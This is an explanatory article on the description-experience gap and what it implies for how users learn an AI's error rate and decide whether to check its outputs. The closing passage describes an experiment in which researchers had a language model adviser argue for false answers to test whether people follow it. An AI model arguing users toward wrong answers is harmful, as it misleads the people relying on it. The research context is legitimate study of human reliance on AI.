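# Being told about AI errors and living through them: the description-experience gap in learning how reliable an AI is

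## Two ways to learn how often an AI is wrong

People choose differently when they read the odds of an outcome than when they learn the same odds by watching outcomes happen. This difference, called the description-experience gap, is clearest with rare outcomes. People who read that something happens one time in ten tend to choose as if it happened more often, while people who have only drawn repeatedly from the same lottery tend to choose as if it happened less often. Psychologists and economists established the pattern in the early 2000s with small-stakes lotteries and have since run dozens of experiments on its size and causes.

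People can learn how often an AI is wrong through description or experience. Description is information about the AI's reliability in words or numbers, such as an accuracy figure or a warning that the tool sometimes invents references. Experience is what a user learns about reliability from a sequence of the AI's outputs and their outcomes. Most users have some of both, in uneven amounts. A new user may have seen only an accuracy figure, while someone who has used the tool every day for a year may have plenty of experience but have forgotten the figure or never seen it.

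*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses vaccination to introduce the difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience. A parent who looks up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis reads that up to 1 child in 1,000 will develop a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 will have seizures. A doctor has the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. The two can disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same figures. Similarly, a new user may know an AI's error rate only from reading it, while a heavy user has also seen how often the AI is wrong in practice. The question is whether they will rely on the AI to the same degree.

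### Checking an AI's work as a gamble

Suppose an AI errs in 2% of cases, and its user can either spend 1 minute checking an output or use it unchecked. Assume that a check always catches an error and that fixing it then takes no extra time, but that an uncaught error wastes L minutes later. Checking is a sure loss of 1 minute, while skipping the check is a gamble with a 2% chance of losing L minutes and a 98% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 0.02 × L minutes on average, so checking saves time on average when L is above 50.

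If an error wastes 100 minutes (L = 100), the gamble loses an average of 2 minutes per case, and the user should check. If an error wastes 30 minutes (L = 30), the gamble loses an average of 0.6 minutes, and she should let the output through. Over 1,000 cases, always checking takes 1,000 minutes, while never checking loses about 2,000 minutes at L = 100 and about 600 at L = 30.

This leaves out a good deal. Real errors tend to cluster in the hard cases, checks miss some of them, and a user who can tell a doubtful output from a safe one should check only the doubtful ones. But the simplified version has the same form as lotteries that researchers have studied for decades, in which people choose between a small certain loss and a small chance of a large one. It also defines "too much" and "too little" reliance, which would otherwise be a matter of taste.

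Reliance means acting on an AI's output without checking or replacing it, which is a behaviour an observer can count. Trust is a user's reported attitude to the AI, and it can change without reliance changing. After a bad week, a user may say she trusts the tool less but keep pasting in its answers because mistakes do little harm in her job. Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the AI's actual reliability. In the example, a user with calibrated reliance checks at L = 100 but not at L = 30. A user who checks in both cases relies too little, and one who checks in neither relies too much.

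Reliance alone is a poor guide to what the user believes. Someone who never checks at L = 30 may think the error rate is anything from zero to 3.3%, since skipping the check is the better choice at all of those rates.

Stated accuracy is the share of outputs users are told the AI gets right, here 98%. Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs among the cases a user has seen. After 20 cases, a user who has seen no errors has an observed accuracy of 100%, and a user who has seen one error has 95%. No user can observe 98% after 20 cases, because each error lowers the figure by five points.

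### How to put experience in a laboratory

In a standard description experiment, a participant reads a full description of two options, for example "$4 with an 80% chance and otherwise nothing, or $3 for sure". She chooses once and usually never learns the outcome. In an experience experiment, she sees two unmarked buttons and learns what they pay by pressing them. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, distinguish three versions of the experience experiment, and each has a rough counterpart in the use of AI.

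With free sampling, the participant presses either button as often as she likes and sees an outcome each time, without winning or losing anything. When she has seen enough, she makes one choice that counts. This resembles a trial period in which a prospective user gives an AI problems whose answers she already knows, then decides whether to adopt it. Participants tend to stop sampling early. *Description- versus experience-based choice* reports that the median is usually between 11 and 33 draws.

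In experiments with repeated choice and feedback on the chosen option only, the participant receives the outcome of each button she presses but doesn't see what the other button would have paid. She can learn about a button only by accepting what it pays, so she has to weigh earning against learning. These experiments are long, with 400 trials in one well-known case. Similarly, a user who does a task by hand never finds out what her AI would have produced.

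In repeated choice with feedback on all options, participants also see what the button they didn't press would have paid. Similarly, if a radiologist writes down her own reading of a scan, sees the AI's reading, and later receives the biopsy result, she learns whether each reading was right, whichever one she acted on.

Learning from experience depends on outcome feedback, which is information after a decision about whether the AI was right. In a laboratory task, people get this feedback within a second of pressing a button, but a wrong figure in a report may be discovered months later or never.

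### The first experiments

In Barron and Erev's *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions* (2003), people chose repeatedly between two buttons and saw only the payoff from the one they pressed. In one problem, one button had an 80% chance of paying 4 points and otherwise paid nothing, while the other always paid 3. Hertwig and colleagues report that people chose the gamble 63% of the time. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described such a choice to people in 1979, only 20% took the gamble. The rare outcome, a 20% chance of getting nothing, put off people who read about it much more than people who experienced it while pressing buttons.

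A general taste for risk does not explain the button-pressers' behaviour. When Barron and Erev offered a choice between a sure gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, participants picked the gamble only 28% of the time. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, they picked the gamble 60% of the time. Both results are what one would expect if participants gave too little weight to the rare outcome, whether it was a win or a loss.

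In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, a decision weight is the influence that an outcome's probability has on a choice. A person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its weight. People overweight a rare outcome when they choose as if it were more likely than it is, and underweight it when they choose as if it were less likely. Researchers infer these weights from choices, and the weights may not match the probabilities people would state. A user can correctly say that her AI errs in 2% of cases and still act as if the rate were 6%, or zero.

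A weakness of comparing 63% with 20% is that Barron and Erev's participants differed from Kahneman and Tversky's in how many choices they made as well as in how they got their information. Someone with hundreds of choices ahead might reasonably choose the option with the higher average payoff, while someone with a single choice might choose the safer one. Hertwig and colleagues separated the two differences by using free sampling, in which people learn from experience and then make only one choice that counts.

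The participants were 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the problems on a screen, and the other half sampled from two buttons for as long as they wished before choosing. The samplers stopped after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. Points were worth 2 cents each. Each student faced three of six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

| Option with the better average payoff | Alternative | Chose the better option after description | Chose the better option after experience |
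|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference went in the direction expected if people underweight rare outcomes after experience, and all were statistically significant except for the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. Across the six problems, the samplers' choices had a correlation of .93 with those of Barron and Erev's participants. Since the samplers made only one paid choice per problem, repeated paid choices cannot explain the pattern.

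The problem most like a user's decision about whether to check an AI's answer is a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss corresponds to checking, and it is slightly the better option because the gamble loses 3.2 on average. Sixteen of the 25 readers chose the sure loss, compared with 7 of the 25 samplers. The groups were small, so the 36-point difference is imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 10 to 60 points.

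Newer data show the same pattern under full feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, recruited 110 people online to compare with language models and gave each person one of four problems for 100 trials. In one problem, participants chose between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise. They chose the gamble 71% of the time, although it lost 0.1 points per trial on average. In the mirror-image problem, the gamble lost 1 point nine times in ten and paid 10 otherwise. Participants chose it 28% of the time, although it gained 0.1 points per trial on average.

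### How large the gap is, and where it shrinks

The best estimate of the gap's size comes from the 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues, who obtained the raw data from almost every free-sampling study they could find. The 80 data sets include about 45,000 choices from experience, made by 4,400 people, and about 31,000 choices from description, made by 2,208 people.

One measure of the gap compares how often people chose the option with the rare outcome after description and after experience. A difference counts as a gap if it is in the direction that would be expected if people underweight rare outcomes after experience. By this measure, the gap was 9.7 percentage points. The other measure compares how many choices prospect theory predicts correctly in each condition, using its standard settings, which assume that people overweight rare outcomes. Its accuracy was 13.4 percentage points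 lower for choices from experience than for choices from description. Correcting for a slight publication bias changed neither result.

A gap of ten to thirteen points is much smaller than the 36 points in the original experiment. Much of the difference comes from the kind of problem. The gap averaged 20.2 points when one option was certain and the other risky. When both were risky, it was about 7.5 points, and it nearly vanished on the first of the two measures. Wulff and colleagues point out that two risky options may each contain a rare outcome, so the distortions can cancel out. Four of the six original problems had a certain option, compared with only 28% of the choices in this part of the meta-analysis.

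The user with a 1-minute check faces the kind of choice with the larger gap, between a certain option and a risky one. If checks took an unpredictable time or missed some errors, both options would be risky and her choice would be closer to the kind with the smaller gap. The rarity of errors is also a disadvantage for her, because in problems with a certain option the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer, and 2% is rarer than anything in the six problems of 2004. The gap shrank a little with practice over the course of a session. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

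The meta-analysis covers only free sampling, but daily use of an AI looks more like repeated choice. For repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option, a preliminary comparison by the same researchers suggests a gap of about the same size when one option is certain.

"Underweighting" here describes choices measured against the true odds. Many researchers have instead asked how people weight the frequencies they actually saw, and their answers conflict. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues tabulated, 12 reported underweighting, 14 reported overweighting, and the rest were somewhere in between or inconclusive. A person who happened to see few bad outcomes can give full weight to everything she saw and still choose as if bad outcomes were less likely than they are. So the evidence for the gap in choices is strong, but the evidence that experience makes people discount the rare events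 they have witnessed is much weaker.

Another objection is that the standard conditions differ in what people learn as well as in how they learn it, as *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out. People who read a description get the complete list of possible outcomes, while people who sample know only the outcomes that have turned up. Similarly, a user who is warned that an AI tool "sometimes cites court cases that do not exist" learns that errors happen, and also learns about a type of error she might never have thought to look for. If the warning changes her behaviour, part of the change may come from learning about that type of error and have little to do with how she weights probabilities.

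### What the gap predicts at a 2% error rate

To get from "people overweight rare outcomes" to a number, one needs a formula for the weights. The standard one comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose between written gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions, and fitted a curve to the results. For losses, the decision weight of an outcome with probability p is

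w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d)

where d sets the strength of the distortion. At d = 1 the weight equals the probability. The median student had d = 0.69. Putting in p = 0.02 gives 0.067 for the numerator and 1.078 for the denominator, and so a weight of about 0.062. A stated 2% counts in the choice as if it were about 6%.

A user who has read the figure would then check at L = 30, because 0.062 × 30 is about 1.9, well above the 1 minute that a check takes. This loses her time on average, since checking saves only 0.6 minutes per case. She also checks at L = 100, which is the right choice. Her switching point, the loss above which she checks, has dropped from 50 minutes to about 16.

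That calculation treats a loss of 30 minutes as 30 times as bad as a loss of 1. In prospect theory, it is less than 30 times as bad, because each additional minute lost hurts a little less. Tversky and Kahneman modeled this by raising losses to a power, with a median exponent of 0.88. They also multiplied losses by a constant because people feel losses more strongly than gains, but both options here are losses, so the constant doesn't affect the comparison. Since 30^0.88 is about 20, the weighted loss becomes 0.062 × 20, or about 1.2. The user still checks, but by a narrow margin.

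*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found stronger curvature for losses, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.71. With that exponent, the weighted loss at L = 30 falls to about 0.7, so the user no longer checks. At L = 100 it is still about 1.6, and she checks. She starts checking at a loss of almost exactly 50 minutes, as she would using plain averages, because the curvature cancels the overweighting. Combining one study's weights with another's curvature is rough, but it shows how much the prediction at L = 30 depends on the parameters chosen.

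Another reason for caution at L = 30 is that 2% lies outside the range of probabilities, 5% to 95%, for which Tversky and Kahneman claimed their curve was a good fit. In their raw data, the median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14. Those amounts are 1.5 and 3.5 times the respective average losses. Checking looks worthwhile to the user at L = 30 only if the factor is at least 1.67, which is between those two values.

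Predicting what a user with only experience will do doesn't require a curve. If she has seen no errors and goes by her own record, she puts the chance of an error at zero, so her expected loss from skipping the check is also zero. She therefore skips it at L = 100, which saves 1 minute per case but loses 2 on average. Hertwig and colleagues' samplers behaved much like this. One problem had a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the 25 samplers who faced it, 12 saw the large loss less often than its true rate implied, and all 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

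| User | Error costs 30 minutes | Error costs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by average losses | Skips the check | Checks |
| Has read "2%", exponent 0.88 | Checks | Checks |
| Has read "2%", exponent 0.71 | Skips the check | Checks |
| Has met no error | Skips the check | Skips the check |

The right-hand column matters most. At L = 100, the reader checks and the user with a clean record does not, whichever exponent is used. At L = 30, the user with a clean record is right not to check, but for a bad reason, and she would make the same choice even if an error lost her a week. Experience can also lead to too much checking. A user who sees one error in her first 20 cases has an observed error rate of 5%, and if she relies on that rate she will check even at L = 30, since 0.05 × 30 is 1.5.

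These predictions about AI users rest on evidence from lottery experiments. The students in those experiments lost points and dollars, whereas an AI's user loses time. The one study of time outcomes in Wulff and colleagues' table, by Kemel and Travers (2016), found that people overweighted rare outcomes after experience, though its participants sampled from a single option. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) notes how simplified the usual laboratory task is, with two options and numerical feedback. Unlike participants pressing unmarked buttons, people come to an AI with opinions about AI, and those who know the subject may notice that an answer looks wrong. Experiments with automated aids test the prediction more directly, because researchers vary the stated reliability and the feedback separately. If people told that an AI errs 2% of the time and people who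 had seen it make no errors checked its answers equally often when errors were serious, the gap would not have carried over to AI.

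## Why experience gives rare errors too little weight

The simplest explanation of the gap is sampling error, the difference between the error rate in the cases a user has seen and the true error rate. Many people who learn from experience have not yet seen the rare outcome, and sampling error misleads even a user with a perfect memory and no bias. The other explanations concern what people remember and how they use it. They matter most for users who have seen many cases, whom sampling error hardly affects.

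### How many uses it takes to meet an error

Suppose again that an AI errs in 2% of uses, that its errors are independent of one another, and that the user notices every one. Her chance of seeing no error in n uses is 0.98^n, which is 67% for 20 uses and 36% for 50. She needs 149 uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Even so, the observed error rate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many users equals the true rate. Take 1,000 users with 20 uses each:

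| Errors met in 20 uses | Observed error rate | Users out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 668 |
| 1 | 5% | 272 |
| 2 | 10% | 53 |
| 3 or more | 15% or more | 7 |

Together, the 1,000 users have seen 20,000 outputs and about 400 errors, which is 2%. But 668 of them have seen no errors, and the other 332 have seen errors at a rate well above 2%. These differences cancel in the average but not in the users' choices. When an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes, everyone should check each output, but the 668 who go by their clean records don't. The 60 who have seen two or more errors can't make up for this, because they can't do more than check every output.

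Wulff and colleagues trace the lopsidedness to the skewness of the binomial distribution, which is (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)) for n cases and a rare outcome with probability p. At a 2% error rate, the skewness is about 1.5 after 20 uses and 0.1 after 3,000, so the distribution is nearly symmetrical for long records. They also write that, short of infinite sampling, a majority of people will meet rare outcomes less often than expected, which is slightly too strong. At the same 2% rate, this holds for the first 34 uses, but after that it depends on the exact number. Between 35 and 49 uses, for example, more than half of users have met at least one error, and even one error is a rate above 2%.

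People in laboratory studies usually draw far fewer samples than they would need. In the 55 data sets where participants chose when to stop sampling, the median was 14 draws for choices between a certain and a risky option. In 36% of all choices, at least one possible outcome had never appeared in the participant's sample. The observed frequencies matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases.

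People may stop sampling early partly because a short sample makes a choice look easy. When Wulff and colleagues compared the two options in each problem, the average payoffs that samplers had seen differed by a median of about 40%, while the true averages in problems that people read differed by a median of 19%. Similarly, after a user has spent 20 minutes checking 20 outputs and found no errors, there seems to be little left to find out.

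### Recalling a handful of cases

A long record removes most sampling error only if the user draws on all of it. Many models of learning assume that people decide from a few remembered cases. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth proposed one of the simplest, the sample-of-N model. In this model, a person draws N outcomes at random from everything she has experienced, compares the averages for the two options, and picks the option with the higher average. She draws a new sample for each choice.

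Suppose a user has seen 3,000 outputs, about 60 of them wrong, and recalls 5 at random when deciding whether to check a new one. With probability 0.98^5, or about 90%, she recalls no errors and skips the check. The length of her record barely affects this probability, because she recalls only 5 outputs however many she has seen. The other 10% of the time, she recalls at least one error, estimates the error rate at 20% or more, and checks. She therefore checks about one output in ten whether an error wastes 30 minutes or 100, although she should check none in the first case and all in the second.

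Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that N = 3 best explained their participants' choices. The same value also fits the two problems from Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment well. People took the losing gamble, which had a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 points, on 71% of trials and the mirror-image gamble on 28%. Three remembered outcomes of the losing gamble contain no loss with probability 0.9^3, or 73%, and a single loss makes their average negative. The model therefore predicts 73% for the losing gamble and 27% for its mirror image.

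The match is impressive for such a crude model, but overall percentages are weak evidence of how people choose. Horowitz and Plonsky gave the same problems to agents built on two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Like people, the agents chose as if they underweighted rare outcomes, but they did so mostly by following the latest result. In the losing gamble, the rule "choose whatever paid best last time" matched 81% to 98% of the agents' choices, depending on the set-up, but only 67% of people's. Researchers have to look at what happens from one trial to the next to tell such processes apart.

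Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, described a pattern that is hard to explain if people respond most to the most recent outcome. Sensitivity to a rare event falls for a few trials after it happens, climbs to a peak some 12 to 15 trials later, and then fades. Horowitz and Plonsky's human participants showed this wave, and were most willing to take the losing gamble exactly three trials after it had lost them 10 points. The language models showed no wave. They reacted strongly on the next trial, but the event had almost no effect on the one after.

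Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev explain the wave with a model in which people look for similar moments in the past. Most of the time they follow sequences of outcomes, and sometimes they respond to trends. A user whose AI has just made its fifth error in about 250 uses might recall what happened after the earlier four. Most likely the next output was correct every time (the probability is 0.98^4, or 92%), so she relaxes. After a long run without errors, nearly all her past uses are comparable to the present one, including those in which the AI erred, so her sample includes errors again. On this account, people rely on small samples because they are looking for patterns, and few past moments closely resemble the present one.

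People also tend to switch after a surprise, even when the surprise supports the choice they just made. In the losing gamble, participants who had played safe and then saw that the gamble would have lost them 10 points switched to it on the next trial 58% of the time, compared with 48% after an ordinary trial.

The wavy recency effect may matter less in AI use than in laboratory tasks. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect of rare events*, found it after rare gains, but after rare losses only when people saw the results of both options. An AI error is a rare loss, and most users see only the result of the option they chose. At a 2% error rate, errors are also 50 uses apart on average, so any such effect would usually have passed before the next error.

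### Extreme outcomes and first outcomes

People don't recall past outcomes evenly, and some kinds of unevenness counteract the underweighting of rare ones. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) studied choices without rare outcomes. Participants clicked on coloured doors, one of which always gave 20 points while another gave 0 or 40 with equal chances. Two other doors took away the same amounts. The same people also made these choices from written descriptions and pie charts, without feedback.

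When gambles were described, the 56 participants analyzed gambled more over losses than over gains, as prospect theory predicts. When they learned about the gambles from experience, they gambled more over gains than over losses. Sampling error can't explain this reversal, because the risky doors had given the better outcome 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses. The reversal appeared again in a second experiment with 27 people, who learned the doors' outcomes in a training period and then chose without feedback. Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people value amounts differently when they learn about them from experience.

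Later work by the same researchers suggests that memory is the cause instead. The best and worst outcomes in a session, here +40 and −40, come to mind more easily than the others, so people choose as if these outcomes happened more often than they did. By the same reasoning, an AI user would give extra weight to the most damaging error she has met. When a disastrous error is also rare, this bias would work against the tendency to give rare errors too little weight.

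Mason and colleagues tested the tendency to underweight rare outcomes against the tendency to overweight extreme ones, with 241 students in the final analysis. One group chose between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the session. After 180 trials with feedback on both options, they still took the gamble 79% of the time. Another group chose between a sure gain of 36 points and a 90% chance of gaining 40. Their rare outcome was 0, which was bad but not extreme, and they gambled 91% of the time. The rare outcome therefore had more influence when it was extreme, but people still behaved as if they underweighted it. A similar comparison with good rare outcomes found a difference of about 18 percentage points.

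Both comparisons are between a choice among gains and a choice among losses. The same differences would appear if people who learn from experience simply gamble more over gains than over losses, as Ludvig and Spetch first proposed. The evidence for the memory explanation therefore comes mostly from other experiments, in which people tended to recall the highest and lowest outcomes. On present evidence, the extremity of outcomes can reverse people's usual attitudes to risk when those outcomes are common, but only makes people underweight them less when they are rare.

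A person's first outcome may also have a lasting influence, which psychologists call outcome primacy. Suppose a user's first case sets her estimate of the error rate, and each later case moves the estimate 5% of the way towards what she has just seen. After 20 uses, the first case still has a weight of 0.95^19, or 38%, compared with 5% in a plain average. If the AI's first output was wrong and the next 19 were right, she puts the error rate at 38%. But the first output is wrong for only 2% of users. For the other 98%, primacy makes a later error count for less.

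The free-sampling experiments provide little evidence for primacy. Wulff and colleagues found that early outcomes predicted the final choice better than late ones in only 2 of 21 studies, while late outcomes predicted it better in 10. Primacy seems more plausible in repeated use, where a bad first result can put someone off before she has gathered any other evidence.

### Whether sampling error explains everything

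Craig Fox and Liat Hadar proposed the simplest account in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006). They argued that people treat the odds they have experienced just as they treat the odds they read. If so, the apparent underweighting of rare outcomes would come almost entirely from samples that contain too few of them.

In one illustration, 2.5% of draws from one button pay 32 points, and 25% of draws from another pay 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only zeros from the first, and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 will therefore see a 3 but never a 32, and will think they are choosing between nothing and a chance of 3 points. They choose the second button, and an experimenter who knows the true odds concludes that they underweight the chance of 32.

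Fox and Hadar then obtained the raw data from the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues. When Fox and Hadar applied prospect theory to the true probabilities, it predicted only 27% of the samplers' choices. When they applied it to the frequencies each sampler had seen, it predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for people who had read descriptions. For the problem with a 2.5% chance of 32, the share of samplers' choices it predicted rose from 12% to 76%.

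People might also have misjudged the frequencies they saw, so Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked for estimates. The median correlation between the estimated and the experienced probabilities was .97, with a typical error of 6 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the estimates were accurate, and six points is a small error when the chance of winning is 80%. But if an AI errs in 2% of cases, six points is three times the rate the user is trying to estimate.

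The improvement from 27% to 69% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Almost any theory predicts that someone who has seen only zeros from one button will choose the other. Her choice is consistent with prospect theory, but it isn't evidence that she overweights rare outcomes, because she hasn't seen one. A proper test requires people who have seen the rare outcome at its true rate.

Ungemach, Chater and Stewart ran such a test in *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?* (2009). Their participants drew a large fixed number of outcomes without replacement, so everyone saw each outcome in its true proportion. The gap was still 18.7 points in one experiment and 22.7 in the other. Early draws predicted choices as well as late ones did, and participants estimated the frequencies accurately. Sampling error, recency and misjudged frequencies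 are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also found that the gap persisted when people sampled the entire set of outcomes.

Another method is to give each reader a description of exactly what one sampler saw. It produced smaller gaps, of 4.8 points in an experiment by Rakow and colleagues and 10 points in one by Hau and colleagues. But this method pushes the gap towards zero. If the sampler never saw the 32-point outcome, her reader is offered a choice between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and both are bound to choose the same option.

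Wulff and colleagues put the average gap at 14.8 points across 11 results from experiments that reduced or removed sampling error. In their own data, they also found 3,681 choices in which the frequencies a person sampled happened to match the true odds to within a tenth, so that 9% or 11% would count as 10%. The gap remained in these choices, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of them to examine separately. They concluded that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap and may be enough to produce one, but that a gap can also arise without it.

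Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from two reanalyses and three new experiments. After controlling for sampling error, they found that people overweighted small probabilities more after experience than after description. They attribute this to regression to the mean, the tendency of imprecise estimates to drift from the extremes towards the middle. This could happen to a user who sees 60 errors in 3,000 cases, a rate of 2%. If she misremembers one case in 20 at random, she forgets 3 of the errors but wrongly recalls 147 correct outputs as errors, so she remembers 204 errors, a rate of 6.8%. Someone who reads that the rate is 2% doesn't have to estimate it from memories of individual cases.

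The type of problem may explain part of the disagreement. The gap in the meta-analysis was small when both options were risky, and two studies, one of them by Glöckner and colleagues, supplied 56% of those choices. Glöckner and colleagues also point out that certainty is information. A reader knows that the 3 points are guaranteed, whereas a sampler knows only that the button has given 3 points every time so far. An AI user knows that a check takes a minute, whether she was told the error rate or learned it from experience, so this part of the laboratory gap may not apply to her.

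Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four causes in a single experiment: sampling error, dislike of unknown odds, the format of the information, and memory. One group read the odds for virtual decks of cards, and four others learned about the decks in different ways, so comparing two groups isolated one cause. Only sampling error produced a statistically significant gap on its own. Weighting curves fitted to the choices showed that people whose samples were accurate overweighted rare outcomes after both description and experience. Some signs suggested that a mixture of the other causes produced a smaller gap.

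These results fit relative underweighting, a compromise view in which people overweight rare outcomes after experience, but less than they do after description. Cubitt and colleagues report that Aydogan and Gao's *Experience and rationality under risk* (2020) supports this view.

### After 30 uses and after 3,000

These accounts lead to similar predictions for a new user but different ones for an experienced one. The table covers a hypothetical user who has seen only her own record and who loses 100 minutes to each uncaught error.

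| Account | After 30 uses | After 3,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error plus prospect theory | 55% of users skip the check and 45% check | Nearly every user checks |
| Five cases recalled at random | Users check about one output in ten | Users check about one output in ten |
| Underweighting of errors already seen | More than 55% skip the check | Users check less often than people who have read "2%" |
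| Regression to the mean | Most users with clean records skip the check | Nearly every user checks |

The 55% in the top row is 0.98^30, the share of users who have seen no error after 30 uses. After 3,000 uses, about 95% of users have an observed error rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. If Fox and Hadar are right, those users should act much like people who have read the true rate. But if people decide from five remembered cases, they have learned almost nothing about when to check from the extra 2,970 uses.

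Under the weighting curve and the exponent of 0.88 in the previous section, someone who has read "2%" gives it a weight of about 6% and narrowly decides to check when an error wastes only 30 minutes. Relative underweighting could lower an experienced user's weight to, say, 4%, and she would then correctly skip the check. She would still check if an error wasted 100 minutes. If her memory instead regressed to the mean, she would remember a rate above 2% and check even more readily than the reader.

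We can fairly safely predict that new users will check too little when errors are costly, because sampling error alone is enough to cause this. For experienced users, the prediction depends on which experiments more closely resemble their situation. The dispute over sampling error concerns free sampling, where the gap that remains with accurate records is uncertain in size and even in direction. Repeated choice is closer to daily use. In that setting, after 180 trials of full feedback, Mason and colleagues' participants still chose a 90% chance of 40 points over a sure 36 on 91% of trials. Prospect theory with accurate frequencies predicts that they would choose the sure 36, so this result better supports the small-sample models. But the rare outcome occurred in one case out of ten, and a user who sees an error only once in 50 cases may remember each one more clearly.

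## Errors that users never learn about

Someone pressing buttons in a lottery experiment sees the result of each press, but an AI's user often acts on an answer without finding out whether it was right. If a tool gives her the wrong date for a treaty and nobody corrects it, she remembers that use as a success. Sampling error shrinks with more use, but errors she never learns about can make the AI seem more reliable than it is, however long she uses it.

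### From error to noticed error

An error can affect a later decision only if the user notices that something is wrong, traces it to the AI, and remembers it when she next decides whether to check. Suppose again that an AI errs in 2% of uses, and the user notices half of the errors and traces them to the AI. She then experiences an error rate of 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. The chance that she notices no error in 50 uses is 0.99^50, or 61%. If she forgets one in five of the errors she noticed, she remembers errors in 0.8% of uses.

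| Share of errors noticed | Experienced error rate | Users who notice none in 50 uses | Loss above which a 1-minute check seems worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 36% | 50 minutes |
| Half | 1% | 61% | 100 minutes |
| One in five | 0.4% | 82% | 250 minutes |

When an AI error wastes 100 minutes, a user who notices fewer than half the errors will skip a check she should make. The errors she doesn't notice still waste her time. She may spend an afternoon looking for the source of a discrepancy the AI caused, then wrongly attribute it to a colleague's spreadsheet.

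More use doesn't correct this. After 3,000 uses, the AI has made about 60 errors and she knows of about 30. Her estimate of the error rate is still half the true rate, but her record is long enough for her to feel sure of it.

Users may notice fewer than half of an AI's errors. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), users of a question-answering model agreed with 61% of its wrong answers when they had no background information. Background information lowered that figure, but it also made users more confident in the judgments they got wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items on which it had low confidence, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

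Users also mistake correct answers for errors. In the question-answering study, they agreed with only 89% of the correct answers. If a user judged 1,000 answers the same way and 2% of them were wrong, she would reject about 8 of the 20 wrong answers and about 108 of the 980 correct ones. If she counted every rejection as an AI error, she would estimate an error rate of almost 12%. So missed errors would lead her to rely on the AI too much only if she didn't treat her own disagreement as proof that the AI was wrong.

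The share of errors that people notice probably falls as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. In one condition, where 10% of items were targets, people missed more than half of them. Pooling several people's labels usually reduces mistakes, but it didn't reduce these misses, because pooling can't correct a mistake that most of the group make.

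These people were looking for targets, not supervising an AI, so applying the finding to AI errors is an inference. If it holds, an AI that improves will seem to have improved more than it has. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of errors that users notice falls from 50% to 30%. The error rate they notice then drops from 5% to 0.6%, so a fivefold improvement looks like an improvement of about eightfold.

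### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust to an AI adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

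The adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it whether to argue for true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group, and it agreed with the participant in two of the four. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

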